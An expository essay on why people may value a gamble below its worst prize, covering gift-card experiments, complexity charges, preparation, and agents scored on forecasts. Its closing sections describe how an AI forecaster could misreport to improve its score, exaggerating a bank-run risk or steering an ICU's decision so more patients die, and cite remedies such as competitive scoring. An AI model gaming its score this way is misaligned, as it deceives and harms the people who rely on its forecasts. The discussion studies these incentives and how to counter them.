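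The labels don't explain every case. In an experiment by Newman and Mochon, which Yang and colleagues discuss, people offered less for an airline voucher when half of all customers would get a free upgrade to first class, even though neither "voucher" nor "promotion" sounds risky. But the effect was much smaller than in Newman and Mochon's other study, which used the word "lottery".

### Paying to open a box

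Mislavsky and Simonsohn propose that people value the gamble below its worst prize because of how they have to buy it. A shop that sells gift cards has no obvious reason to make customers flip a coin for one. People may become suspicious of a purchase with an unexplained step, even if the step adds no risk. The earlier experiments had added such a step to the gamble but not to the sure prize.

They therefore added the same step to both. In one experiment with 604 people, some priced a Target gift card that they could buy directly. Others priced the right to open a locked box and take out a card, or a token that they could exchange for a card. These were the average prices.

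| How people get the card | Certain $50 card | Certain $100 card | Even chance of $50 or $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy it outright | $43.50 | $86.49 | |
| Open a locked box | $29.44 | $51.47 | $25.23 |
| Exchange a token | $31.64 | $65.93 | $37.23 |

Both gambles show the uncertainty effect when compared with a $50 card bought outright, but most of the drop in price also occurs without any risk. People who had to open a box priced the gamble about $4 below the certain $50 card, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people with tokens priced it about $6 above. The minimum share of people who valued the gamble less than the certain card was 20% for the box and 3% for the token, and neither figure was significantly greater than zero.

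In a laboratory experiment with 219 people, where some purchases were real, participants offered $38.70 for a $50 Amazon card bought outright, $30.47 for the same card in a box, and $39.24 for a box with an even chance of $50 or $100. They clearly valued the gamble more than the certain card when both came in a box.

We can take this into account by describing the outcomes more finely. "A $50 card" becomes two outcomes, a $50 card bought outright and a $50 card from a locked box, and the second has a lower utility. The gamble's worst prize is then the card from the locked box, so people who prefer a card bought outright to the gamble don't violate dominance. In the laboratory experiment, this change is enough to restore the usual order, in which a gamble is worth at least as much as its worst prize.

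Even under the finer description, the prices in the table don't fit expected utility so neatly. If prices are a rough guide to utility, the gamble should be worth about $40, halfway between the two certain cards from a box, but people offered $25. For tokens the halfway point is about $49, and people offered $37. Some dislike of the gamble therefore remains, although ordinary risk aversion could explain the shortfall for tokens. Mislavsky and Simonsohn suspect that drawing an unlabelled card is even odder than taking a labelled one from a box, so oddness may again explain part of the remaining dislike.

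A card that works is just as useful after it leaves the box, so it seems more likely that the box lowers the price because buyers doubt they will get a working card. We can represent that doubt by adding a worthless card as another outcome, without distinguishing two kinds of $50 card. A buyer who would pay $43.50 for a card outright, and cares only about the average value, would pay $29.44 for one in a box if they thought there was about a 32% chance that it was worthless. The experimenters would then have described the lottery wrongly from the buyer's point of view, because its worst prize would be much worse than a $50 card.

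Mislavsky and Simonsohn have no example of a purchase that is risky but entirely normal, so they can't rule out that oddness merely strengthens a dislike of risk. Making the sure prize odd can also distort its comparison with the gamble. People rated a coin flip that pays $50 on either side as odder than one with two different prizes, so the risky label that Yang and colleagues gave the sure prize may have lowered its price for a reason that didn't apply to the gamble. Still, someone who strongly dislikes uncertainty itself should show it even when the certain and uncertain purchases are equally odd, and people making real purchases in the laboratory didn't.

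### Charging for each possible prize

Some economists have built a dislike of complicated gambles into V. In a model by Indira Puri, the value of a lottery is its expected utility minus a charge that depends on how many different prizes are possible:

V(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x) − κ(n).

Here n is the number of possible prizes. κ(1), the charge when the outcome is certain, is zero, and κ(n) never falls as n grows. If κ(n) is the same for every n above 1, it is the fixed charge for uncertainty from the earlier example. It could also grow slowly, like the logarithm of n.

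For a gamble that gives A with probability q and otherwise B, the value is

u(B) + q·(u(A) − u(B)) − κ(2).

So the agent prefers B for certain to the gamble whenever q·(u(A) − u(B)) is less than κ(2). Suppose utility is the number of dollars and κ(2) is 5. A coin flip between $50 and $100 is worth 70, which doesn't conflict with dominance. But a flip between $50 and $58 is worth 49, so the agent prefers $49.50 for certain to the flip and has the three-outcome pattern.

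Any positive charge, however small, makes the agent violate dominance for some prizes, as long as prizes can be arbitrarily close in utility. This happens when A is so close to B that the possible gain doesn't cover the charge, and C is just below B.

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, derive Puri's formula and a broader class of models from conditions on preferences. In the broader class, the charge can depend on the probabilities of the prizes but not on the prizes themselves, so a coin flip between $1 and $2 has the same charge as one between $1,000 and $2,000. They also give a counterexample to Puri's theorem, in which preferences satisfy her stated conditions but don't fit the formula.

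Their conditions include dominance, but only between lotteries with the same set of probabilities. For example, an agent must prefer a flip between A and B to a flip between two worse prizes. The condition doesn't apply to a choice between the flip and C for certain, because a certain outcome has a single probability of 1. An agent can therefore satisfy all their conditions and still have the three-outcome pattern.

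Dong and Mononen cite an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger as evidence that people dislike gambles with more distinct prizes. Participants valued a gamble with a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. The experimenters then replaced the 60% chance of $20 with a 30% chance of $19.50 and a 30% chance of $20.50. The certain sum that participants found as good as the gamble fell by 47 cents on average, whereas expected utility predicts a fall of less than one cent. Listing the $20 prize twice, without changing it, made almost no difference.

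A charge of about 47 cents for a third prize is far too small to explain the original prices for certificates. If people value a $100 certificate at twice the $26.10 they offer for a $50 one, the ticket is worth $39.15 on average. To bring that down to $16.12, the charge for a second prize would have to be about $23, almost as much as they offer for the $50 certificate. The charge may be larger for the step from certainty to two prizes than for the step from two to three, but it would have to be about fifty times as large.

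A charge that depends only on the number of prizes is also hard to reconcile with the effect of the odds. With a $23 charge, people should offer only about $3 for a ticket with a 1% chance of the $100 certificate and a $50 certificate otherwise. But Gneezy and colleagues found no effect at such lopsided odds, and Mislavsky and Simonsohn report a median offer of $37.50 for that ticket. Sonsino's results fit such a charge better, since his participants undervalued gambles more often when the better prize was less likely.

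Dong and Mononen also allow a charge proportional to 1 − Σ p(x)². With two prizes, this charge is largest for a coin flip and approaches zero near certainty. If we set it to $23 for the flip, the ticket with a 1% chance of $100 is worth about $25.45, so close to the certificate's $26.10 that a survey could easily miss the difference. But with a 20% chance, the ticket is worth about $16.60, so this charge still doesn't fit an effect that occurs only near even odds.

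We can also put Puri's charge into the outcomes, as we did with the fixed charge earlier, and this makes sense if people enjoy a prize less after a draw. But if the charge stands for the effort of working out what a gamble is worth, people have already made that effort by the time they choose. They can't get it back by taking C, and B is as good after the draw as without one, so the effort is no reason to turn down the flip.

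## Having to prepare before the draw

A coin flip between two good prizes can also be worth less than either of them if people have to prepare before they know which one they will get. Suppose someone likes soup best for lunch, then potatoes, then bread. Before sitting down they must fetch a spoon or a fork, and they can't go back for the other one. These are the utilities of each food with each utensil.

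| | Spoon | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 3 | −4 |
| Potatoes | −4 | 2 |
| Bread | 1 | 1 |

If they know what is for lunch, they fetch the right utensil, so soup for certain is worth 3, potatoes 2 and bread 1. If a coin flip will decide between soup and potatoes, a spoon gives them an average of ½·3 + ½·(−4) = −0.5, and a fork gives them ½·(−4) + ½·2 = −1. The best they can do is −0.5, so they would rather have bread. This is the three-outcome pattern, with soup as A, potatoes as B and bread as C.

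If they see the coin land before they fetch anything, they get soup with a spoon or potatoes with a fork. The flip is then worth 2.5, and they prefer it to bread. The foods and the odds are the same as before, and the only change is that they learn the result earlier.

The six numbers in the table are an ordinary utility function over enriched outcomes, each a food with a utensil. The proof that no utility function fits the pattern treated the flip as an equal mixture of A for certain and B for certain. Here, soup for certain means soup with a spoon, and potatoes for certain means potatoes with a fork. An equal mixture of these is worth 2.5, but this person can get it only by seeing the coin land before choosing a utensil. The flip they face, with a spoon already in hand, can end in potatoes with a spoon, which is much worse than bread, so turning it down doesn't violate dominance.

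The trader who collected two fees from the agent with the fixed charge would leave this person better off. Before the toss, the person pays 0.1 to swap the flip for bread, but still fetches a spoon. If the coin selects soup, they pay another 0.1 to swap the bread for soup and end up with 2.8. If it selects potatoes, they keep the bread, worth 0.9 after the first fee. The average is 1.85, compared with −0.5 for keeping the flip.

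They might also be able to carry both utensils. If doing so lowers the flip's value by 1, the flip is worth 1.5, so they prefer it to guaranteed bread but not to guaranteed potatoes. The three-outcome pattern returns only if carrying both lowers the value by more than 1.5.

### Choosing the best preparation

Let u(x, a) be the utility of outcome x after preparation a. An agent that faces the lottery p chooses the preparation with the highest average, so the value of the lottery is

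V(p) = max over a of Σ p(x) · u(x, a).

For any one preparation, the average for a mixture λp + (1 − λ)q is λ times its average for p plus (1 − λ) times its average for q. Now take the preparation that is best for the mixture. It may not be the best one for p or for q, so its averages for them are at most V(p) and V(q). Therefore

V(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).

A function with this property is convex. The right-hand side is what the agent could expect if it learned whether it faced p or q before preparing. The difference between the two sides is therefore the value of learning this in advance. In the lunch example, that value is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. The two sides are equal only if a single preparation is best for both p and q.

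If p and q are equally good and no single preparation is best for both, their mixture is worse than either. This violates betweenness and therefore independence, so no utility function over the foods can represent the ranking. The shape of V alone doesn't show this, since other functions of the lotteries represent the same ranking. Practical preparation can't explain an agent that prefers a mixture to both of its components, because the mixture's value is at most the weighted average of V(p) and V(q), which is never more than the larger of the two.

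Having to prepare before the draw can't explain a jump at certainty either. If soup has probability p, fetching the spoon is worth 7p − 4 and fetching the fork is worth 2 − 6p. The person prefers bread if the chance of soup is between 1/6 and 5/7. With a 999 in 1,000 chance of soup, they fetch the spoon, and the lottery is worth 2.993, compared with 3 for certain soup. Arbital argued that the value of certainty for planning should grow smoothly with confidence, as it does here. The fixed penalty of 2, which applied in full to a 999 in 1,000 chance, must therefore come from something other than preparation.

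The rule that subtracts eight times the variance, by contrast, could come from preparation. Suppose the agent must prepare for some level of utility m, which might be a forecast, and loses eight times the square of the difference between m and the utility it gets. For the flip between 3 and 2, the best choice is m = 2.5. The difference is then 0.5 either way, so the loss is 2, the same as the penalty in the earlier example.

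The flip can rank below B only if A is worse than B after the agent has prepared for B. Otherwise, the agent could prepare as if it were sure to get B, and the flip would be worth at least as much as getting B for certain. The lunch example meets this condition, because soup with a fork is worse than potatoes with a fork. The gift certificates don't seem to, because someone who has planned to spend $50 on books is no worse off when the certificate turns out to be for $100.

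### Spending before the income is known

Economists studied this structure through decisions about saving and spending. In *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) considered how people's choice of lotteries depends on when they decide what to consume and when the lotteries resolve. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarises the earlier work as showing that a lottery's utility doesn't equal its expected utility if the person has to make consumption decisions while waiting for the result.

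*Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) gives the example of a worker who may get a promotion with a large pay rise some years from now. If she knew she would get it, she could spend more today, but if she spends more without knowing, she may end up in debt and have too little later.

Suppose, for example, that she has $200,000 to spend over two periods if she gets the promotion and $72,000 if she doesn't, with equal odds. Her utility in each period is the square root of the thousands of dollars she spends, and she can borrow and save without interest. If she learns the result first, she splits the money evenly and gets a total utility of 20 or 12, an average of 16. If she has to choose her first-period spending before she learns the result, her best choice is about $48,000, and the average falls to about 15.5.

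A certain total of about $121,000 would be equally good, but she would then spend about $60,000 in the first period. Because the best first-period spending differs between the certain total and the risky one, a half-and-half mixture of the two is slightly worse than either. Her preferences over total income therefore violate independence. They don't violate dominance, because a plan made for the smaller total also works if she gets the larger one. Her preferences over what she spends in each period still fit expected utility.

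Economists call these preferences induced, because they come from other preferences together with the best plan for each lottery. *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) analyses them for temporal risks, which resolve only after the person has had to make some decisions. An observer who sees the worker's choices among incomes but not her spending plans could easily conclude that she rejects expected utility.

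### Wanting to know when there is nothing to do

Someone may want to know early even if the news can't change anything they do. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for the choices of a person who cares when a lottery's uncertainty resolves. In this theory, the worker may prefer to hear about the promotion now even if she has no savings and can't borrow.

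Ergin and Sarver prove that, given their other axioms, any preference for early resolution can be represented as if the person took a hidden action after the early news and before the rest of the uncertainty resolved. The worker might prepare by buying furniture that suits a higher or a lower income, or she might prepare mentally. The theorem establishes only that her choices are the same as if she took such an action, so she may in fact do neither.

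Which action is hidden can matter in practice. In another of Ergin and Sarver's examples, a student has to rank two schools and may turn out to be eligible for only one. If she wants to find a house near her school, running the same admissions process earlier helps. If she wants to avoid the effort of comparing schools she can't attend, running it earlier doesn't help unless she learns which schools are open to her before she ranks them.

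Feelings during the wait are harder to treat as preparation. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020), in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity*, model people as disliking risk because thinking about what they don't know is unpleasant. If thinking about it is pleasant, the model predicts that they will seek risk, as a basketball fan might by betting on a favourite player's free throw. Similarly, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden, in *Let Me Dream On*, suggest that lottery ticket holders may prefer a later draw because they enjoy hoping.

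The need to prepare can't explain a preference for a later draw, because someone who gets the news early can still do whatever they would have done without it. A person who pays to delay the news must care about something else, such as the hope itself. A preference for early news could come from either planning or dread. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that making consumption uncertain, instead of income, removes the planning motive, because people can't change their consumption once they know what it will be.

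Feelings also change over time, unlike utensils. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a model in which people have anticipatory feelings before uncertainty resolves. As Ergin and Sarver describe the model, these feelings affect utility more in the early stages than later, so a person's ranking of lotteries can change as the draw approaches.

For example, suppose a coin flip between prizes worth 3 and 2 would make someone anxious for the week before it, and this anxiety lowers the flip's value to them by 2. On Monday the flip is worth 0.5, so they choose a certain prize worth 1. By Sunday the week has passed and the flip is worth 2.5, so they would swap the certain prize for it. If they foresee on Monday that they will swap, they will be anxious all week anyway, so they want to give up the option to swap. Someone who cares only about practical preparation never has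 a reason to give up an option, since they can ignore it.

### Outcomes that nobody tells the agent

People sometimes never learn the outcome of a lottery they care about. Alaoui (2008), in *The value of useless information*, discusses Huntington's disease, an incurable disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. The studies he cites find much less demand for prenatal tests than for tests of adults' own status. Since symptoms on average begin between the ages of 35 and 55, parents who decline the prenatal test may never find out whether their child has the disease. Alaoui reads this as a preference for remaining in doubt. The evidence is ambiguous, because parents may also decline the test to avoid its small risk of miscarriage or out of worry that others will treat the child differently.

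He argues that adding "observed" or "unobserved" to the outcomes can't represent such a preference. Suppose a cook doesn't know whether the omelet they served was good, and nothing further depends on it. If the cook were certain it was good, being told so would add nothing, so "good, observed" and "good, unobserved" must have the same utility. The same goes for a bad omelet. Finding out therefore has the same average utility as not finding out, whatever the odds, so the cook must be indifferent.

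Using a single outcome, "in doubt", doesn't work either, because a utility function assigns each outcome one fixed number. The utility of being in doubt should approach that of a good omelet as the chance of a good omelet approaches 1, and that of a bad omelet as the chance approaches 0.

Alaoui instead treats a lottery that never resolves as a prize, whose value is the utility of the observed outcome the agent finds equally good. Suppose someone's talent is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and the utility of learning it is its square root. Finding out is worth ½·0 + ½·10 = 5 on average. If the person finds never knowing as good as learning that their talent is 50, the average, then never knowing is worth √50, or about 7.1. In one of Alaoui's examples, a person with a stronger preference for staying in doubt accepts a 1/2 chance of $100 instead of a 2/3 chance, because the effort needed for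 the better chance would reveal something about their talent.

In another example, someone will never learn how well they performed a task. They prefer equal chances of a bad, mediocre and good performance to equal chances of a bad and a good one, and they prefer either lottery to certainty of a mediocre one. The first lottery is a two-to-one mixture of the second lottery and the certain mediocre performance, yet it ranks above both. V therefore can't be convex, so no practical preparation could produce this ranking.

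Alaoui's argument rules out only one way of enriching the description of outcomes. The cook's confidence is what changes, and "a good omelet that the cook thought had an even chance of being good" can have its own utility without contradicting anything Alaoui assumes about certainty. His own solution also enriches the outcomes, by adding unresolved lotteries to the list of final prizes, and it keeps independence for lotteries over this longer list.

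### Whether the time of learning belongs in the outcome

In *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, LessWrong users debated the case of someone who would rather have a trip to Ecuador than a laptop, and a laptop than a trip to Iceland. This person still prefers a coin flip between the two trips to one between Ecuador and the laptop, because they can prepare if they know they will travel.

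Suppose Ecuador is worth 10 with preparation and 4 without, Iceland is worth 6 with preparation, and the laptop is worth 7, or 4 after wasted preparation. A fair coin flip between the two trips is worth 8 with preparation. A flip between Ecuador and the laptop is worth 7 with preparation and 5.5 without. Replacing the laptop with Iceland improves the flip even though Iceland is worse on its own, so the preferences seem to violate independence.

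Several participants replied that the theorem's lotteries are over complete descriptions of what happens. "A trip to Ecuador" leaves out whether the traveller prepared, so it isn't a complete outcome. "A laptop after a month of pointless preparation" and "a laptop" are different outcomes, and independence holds once they are described separately. The original poster objected that real choices would then need an enormous number of outcomes. That is a fair complaint about using the theory, but it doesn't show that the preferences conflict with the theorem.

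In the trip and lunch examples, the outcomes don't need to include when the person learns the result of the draw. Soup with a spoon is equally good whether the news came at noon or at one. The time matters only because it determines which lotteries over foods and utensils the person can get. It matters more directly when people feel hope or dread while they wait, since two people with the same soup and spoon may have felt very different during the last hour.

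One participant claimed that the agent's own state of knowledge can't be part of the outcome. Another asked why not, if what one's loved ones know can be. The four axioms don't restrict what an outcome may describe, but they require the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes. If "soup after an hour of not knowing whether it would be soup" is an outcome, the agent must also rank the lottery that gives it for certain. No one who understood that lottery could face it, because they would know all along that they were getting soup. An odd outcome like soup with a fork doesn't have this problem, since a person can be certain of getting it. The problem is less severe if the outcome describes anxiety instead of ignorance, since a person can be sure of soup and still have an anxious hour for some other reason.

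## An agent that is scored on its predictions

A person who publishes forecasts may care about how good they turn out to be as well as about what happens. Suppose an agent has to state probabilities for A, B and C before it learns which one it will get. If it gave the outcome x a probability of f(x) and x then occurs, its utility is

u(x) + k · ln f(x).

The second term is k times the log score, a common scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a probabilistic forecast according to what then happens. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, and positive numbers below 1 have negative logarithms, so the agent loses nothing if it was certain of the outcome and loses more the less likely it thought the outcome was. The number k measures how much the agent cares about its score.

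The log score is proper, which means an honest forecast has the highest expected score. If the true probabilities are p(x), replacing an honest forecast with f changes the expected log score by Σ p(x) · ln(f(x)/p(x)). Since ln t is never more than t − 1, this change is at most Σ (f(x) − p(x)), which is zero because f and p each sum to 1.

The agent therefore forecasts honestly, and a lottery is worth

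V(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x) + k · Σ p(x) · ln p(x).

The second sum is the negative of the lottery's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. So V is expected utility minus k times entropy. A guaranteed outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Entropic Decision Making* (2020) describes an earlier proposal by Meginniss to add an entropy term to expected utility, probably as a way to measure variance.

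With the usual utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the flip between A and B is worth 2.5 − k · ln 2. The agent prefers getting C for certain to taking the flip once k exceeds 1.5/ln 2, which is about 2.16. With k = 3, the outcomes have these values.

| Outcome | Probability the agent gave it | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 3 |
| B | 100% | 2 |
| C | 100% | 1 |
| A | 50% | 0.92 |
| B | 50% | −0.08 |

The flip is worth the average of the last two rows, 0.42, so this agent has the three-outcome pattern. It doesn't violate dominance, because the values in both rows are lower than the 1 it gets from C. If k is between 2.16 and 2.89, outcome A is still better than C when the agent forecasts A at one half, and the agent turns down the flip only because the flip's average value is lower than C's.

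The forecast works like the spoon or fork in the lunch example, so V is again convex, with no jump at certainty. With k = 3, a lottery that gives a 99.9% chance of A and otherwise B is worth about 2.98. The agent prefers C to such a lottery only if the chance of A is between roughly 12% and 73%.

The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, produces the same pattern. It assigns 1 to the outcome that occurred and 0 to the others, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the forecast probabilities. For the flip, an honest forecast has a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½ whichever way the coin lands. If the agent multiplies the penalty by 4, the flip is worth 0.5, again less than C. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 1 − Σ p(x)², one of the charges for complexity that Dong and Mononen allow. For gambles between A and B, four times this amount is eight times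 the variance, so the agent ranks them as the earlier variance rule did.

### Outcomes with forecasts attached

No utility function over A, B and C fits this agent, but its preferences are ordinary expected utility over pairs. Each pair consists of an outcome and the forecast the agent made, and has the utility

U(x, f) = u(x) + k · ln f(x).

A lottery over pairs is worth the probability-weighted average of U, so independence holds. An equal mixture of A for certain and B for certain consists of A and B each forecast at 100%, and it is worth 2.5. As in the lunch example, the flip that the agent turns down is a different lottery from this mixture.

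If the agent assigns probability zero to an outcome that then occurs, its log score is minus infinity, which can't serve as a utility in the theorem. To avoid this, one can require the forecast to give every possible outcome a positive probability, or use the Brier score, whose worst value is finite.

Adding forecasts to the outcomes avoids the difficulty with "soup after an hour of not knowing", an outcome that no one can knowingly be sure of getting. A recorded forecast can differ from the true odds, so an experimenter can create lotteries that an honest and well-informed agent would never produce. For example, the experimenter could submit a forecast of one half on the agent's behalf and then give the agent A for certain. The agent should value this lottery at 0.92.

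If the agent forecasts 90% for A and 10% for B before a fair flip, A is worth 2.68 and B is worth −4.91, so the flip is worth about −1.11. That is 3.61 less than the plain average of 2.5. Of this loss, 2.08 comes from the unpredictability of the coin and would remain with an honest forecast, and the other 1.53 comes from the error in the forecast. The expected log penalty is always the sum of these two parts, which are called the entropy and the divergence.

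A sharper test fixes the forecast at one third for each of A, B and C. The score is then 3 · ln(1/3), or about −3.30, whatever happens. The flip is worth −0.80 and C for certain is worth −2.30, so the agent should now prefer the flip. An agent with a fixed penalty for uncertainty would still prefer C. Both agents prefer C to the flip in the original choice, but an experimenter can tell them apart by controlling the forecast.

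### A record of many rounds

An agent that makes many forecasts may care about its prediction history, the record of all its forecasts. Suppose a machine shows a red or a green light in each of ten rounds. Before each round the agent forecasts the next light, and it cares only about its total log score.

One machine tosses a fair coin for every round. The agent's best forecast is one half each time, so its total score is 10 · ln ½, or about −6.93. Another machine tosses a fair coin once and then repeats the same colour. An agent that knows this loses ln 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, for a total of about −0.69. The agent strongly prefers the repeating machine.

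Both machines have a 50% chance of ending on green, so a utility function over the final light would make the agent indifferent between them. In each round, the two machines also have the same odds as each other, so the agent would still be indifferent if its utility were the sum of a separate utility for each round's light.

Even assigning a utility to each full sequence of ten lights can't represent the agent's preferences. If the agent knows that the machine will always show green, or that it will always show red, its total score is 0. The repeating machine is an equal mixture of these two sequences, yet it is worth −0.69, less than either. This ranking violates betweenness unless the outcomes include the forecasts. The outcomes then differ, because the agent's first-round forecast is 50% with the repeating machine and 100% with a machine it knows will always show green.

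### A taste for surprise

Some people watch sport because they can't predict the result. Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, model an agent that enjoys being surprised. An imaginary adversary knows the lottery and chooses the forecast y that makes the expected error σ(x, y) as small as possible. The agent then gains what the adversary loses:

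V(p) = Σ p(x) · v(x) + min over y of Σ p(x) · σ(x, y).

The agent with the log score subtracts its smallest expected forecast error from expected utility, whereas this agent adds it, which reverses the shape of V. Each forecast corresponds to an ordinary expected utility. The scored agent chooses the forecast that makes this highest, so its V is convex. The adversary chooses the forecast that makes it lowest, so this agent's V is concave and the agent likes mixtures. Corrao and colleagues contrast their model with Machina's preferences for temporal risks, which are convex and so give no reason to randomise.

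This agent can't have the three-outcome pattern, since surprise only adds to the value of the flip between A and B. But it can have the mirror image, preferring a flip between B and C to getting A for certain, although A is better than both prizes. If the agent adds four times the Brier penalty to the utilities 3, 2 and 1, the flip is worth 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, while A for certain is worth 3.

In an example from the paper, a win for a fan's team is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, and the fan adds γ times the squared error of the adversary's forecast. If the team wins with probability p, the match is worth

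2p − 1 + 4γ · p(1 − p).

If γ is 1, the best chance of winning is 3/4, which makes the match worth 1.25, compared with 1 for a certain win. The adversary then forecasts an average result of 0.5. A win is worth 1 + 0.25 and a loss is worth −1 + 2.25, so the fan enjoys both equally. If γ is at most ½, the fan prefers a certain win.

The two agents also have different preferences about correlation. Corrao and colleagues consider two rounds in which the adversary sees the first result before forecasting the second. Their agent prefers the results to be independent, because any correlation that improves the adversary's second forecast reduces the surprise. The agent that watched the ten lights preferred the machine that repeated itself. Free information never makes the scored agent worse off, but an agent that likes surprise may make deliberate mistakes even when information is free, because better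 decisions can make its payoffs easier to predict.

Good evidence shows that people sometimes like to randomise, which fits a concave V. It is weaker evidence that surprise is the reason. Corrao and colleagues prove that every concave and suitably smooth V can be represented using an adversarial forecaster. This forecaster is imaginary, so an experimenter can't fix its forecast at one third each and see whether the preferences change.

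### Forecasts that change the odds

The log score and the Brier score reward honesty if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but public forecasts often do. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can make drivers change their routes (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

A predictor can have such an effect without aiming at it. In an experiment from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly took either one box or two while an AI system predicted their choices. When the system always predicted two boxes, it became significantly more accurate over time because people took two boxes more often. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

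An agent that cares about its score would have a reason to use this kind of influence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system forecasts a run with probability p, the true probability is

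p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if it equals the probability that it brings about. This formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, and all three are honest forecasts. We can calculate the expected Brier penalty for each and for the two extreme forecasts.

| Forecast of a run | True chance after the forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.162 |
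| 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.108 |

A forecaster that had to be honest would avoid 60% and be indifferent between 10% and 90%, although the bank's customers would not be. If it could give any forecast, it would do best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast overstates the danger and makes a run very likely, even though the forecaster has no interest in the bank. With the log score, the best forecast is instead about 97%.

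An agent can improve its expected score here by misreporting, because a proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is optimal only when the forecast doesn't affect the odds. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 70%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by a quarter of a point. Near the honest forecast, a small exaggeration reduces accuracy by almost nothing but makes the event noticeably more predictable. The best forecast under the Brier score is 80%, which raises the true chance to only 72.5% but lowers the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.41.

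Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some forms of influence. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only best one when the odds are fixed. The problem can occur even when there is only one fixed point. They also show that if the influence is drawn at random in a sufficiently smooth way, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

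In their simulations with five outcomes, the best forecast was on average 0.10 from the true odds, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The influence was linear and randomly generated, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasts.

A better scoring rule helps only partly. With two outcomes, some rules bring the agent's best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stakes must then vary enormously. An error near a two-thirds chance might cost a human expert millions of dollars, while the same error near one half might cost only cents. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best forecast this close to honest. And when several forecasts are honest, a strictly proper rule still makes the agent prefer the more extreme ones. This is the scored agent's dislike of entropy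 again, but now the agent can act on it by changing the lottery.

### Forecasts that steer a decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is wrong because the patient then gets the care, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because the patient then doesn't. The forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of these patients die.

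One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct pair of forecasts then exists, as long as the forecasts affect the patient only through the hospital's response. In this example, the correct forecasts are 20% with the care and 90% without it.

The forecaster can still improve its expected score by lying, because it can influence which of its two forecasts the hospital will test. Hudson points out that its best answer is to forecast a 90% chance of death without the care and more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecast of 90% is accurate. A 90% chance of death is easier to predict than a 20% chance, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.18 instead of 0.32. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this incentive to lie is unavoidable for a single forecaster if the scoring rule treats all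 outcomes alike and the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson therefore proposes using two or more forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's score. If a forecaster steers the hospital towards a more predictable option, the others' scores rise by as much as its own, so it gains nothing. It can gain only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that the decision maker then takes the option it prefers in every equilibrium, and that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of scoring guarantees this. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true odds.

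Hudson also trained models in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without a rival became more accurate about the actions a simulated decision maker took, but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and utility continued to improve. Hudson deliberately built the incentive to steer into the training, so the experiment shows that competitive scoring can work, but not how often the problem arises.

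Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring an estimate of the divergence alone, so that the forecaster is penalized for errors but not for unpredictability. Nobody can estimate the divergence from a single result, because the expected value of any score based on one result is linear in the true probability, whereas the divergence is zero at the correct forecast and positive on either side of it. An estimate requires at least two independent results with the same probability, which is feasible for many similar patients but hardly for one bank.

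Either remedy would also remove the three-outcome pattern from the agent we began with. If a rival makes the same honest forecast, their log scores cancel. If the agent is penalized only for divergence, an honest forecast incurs no penalty. In both cases the flip is worth 2.5, and the agent prefers it to C.

### Whether training rewards a predictable world

Developers train language models to predict text by minimizing a loss equal to the negative of the log score. One might conclude that a sufficiently capable model will behave like the forecaster at the newspaper. To be accurate about a world that reacts to its predictions, such a model would have to find a fixed point, and if there were several, training would seem to favour the one with the best score.

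Whether this follows depends on the training method. If developers tried many versions of a model, let each one influence the world and kept the version with the best score, they would favour models that make the world predictable. Gradient descent, the usual method, makes small changes to a model to fit results that have already occurred. It treats those results as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for having made them easier to predict.

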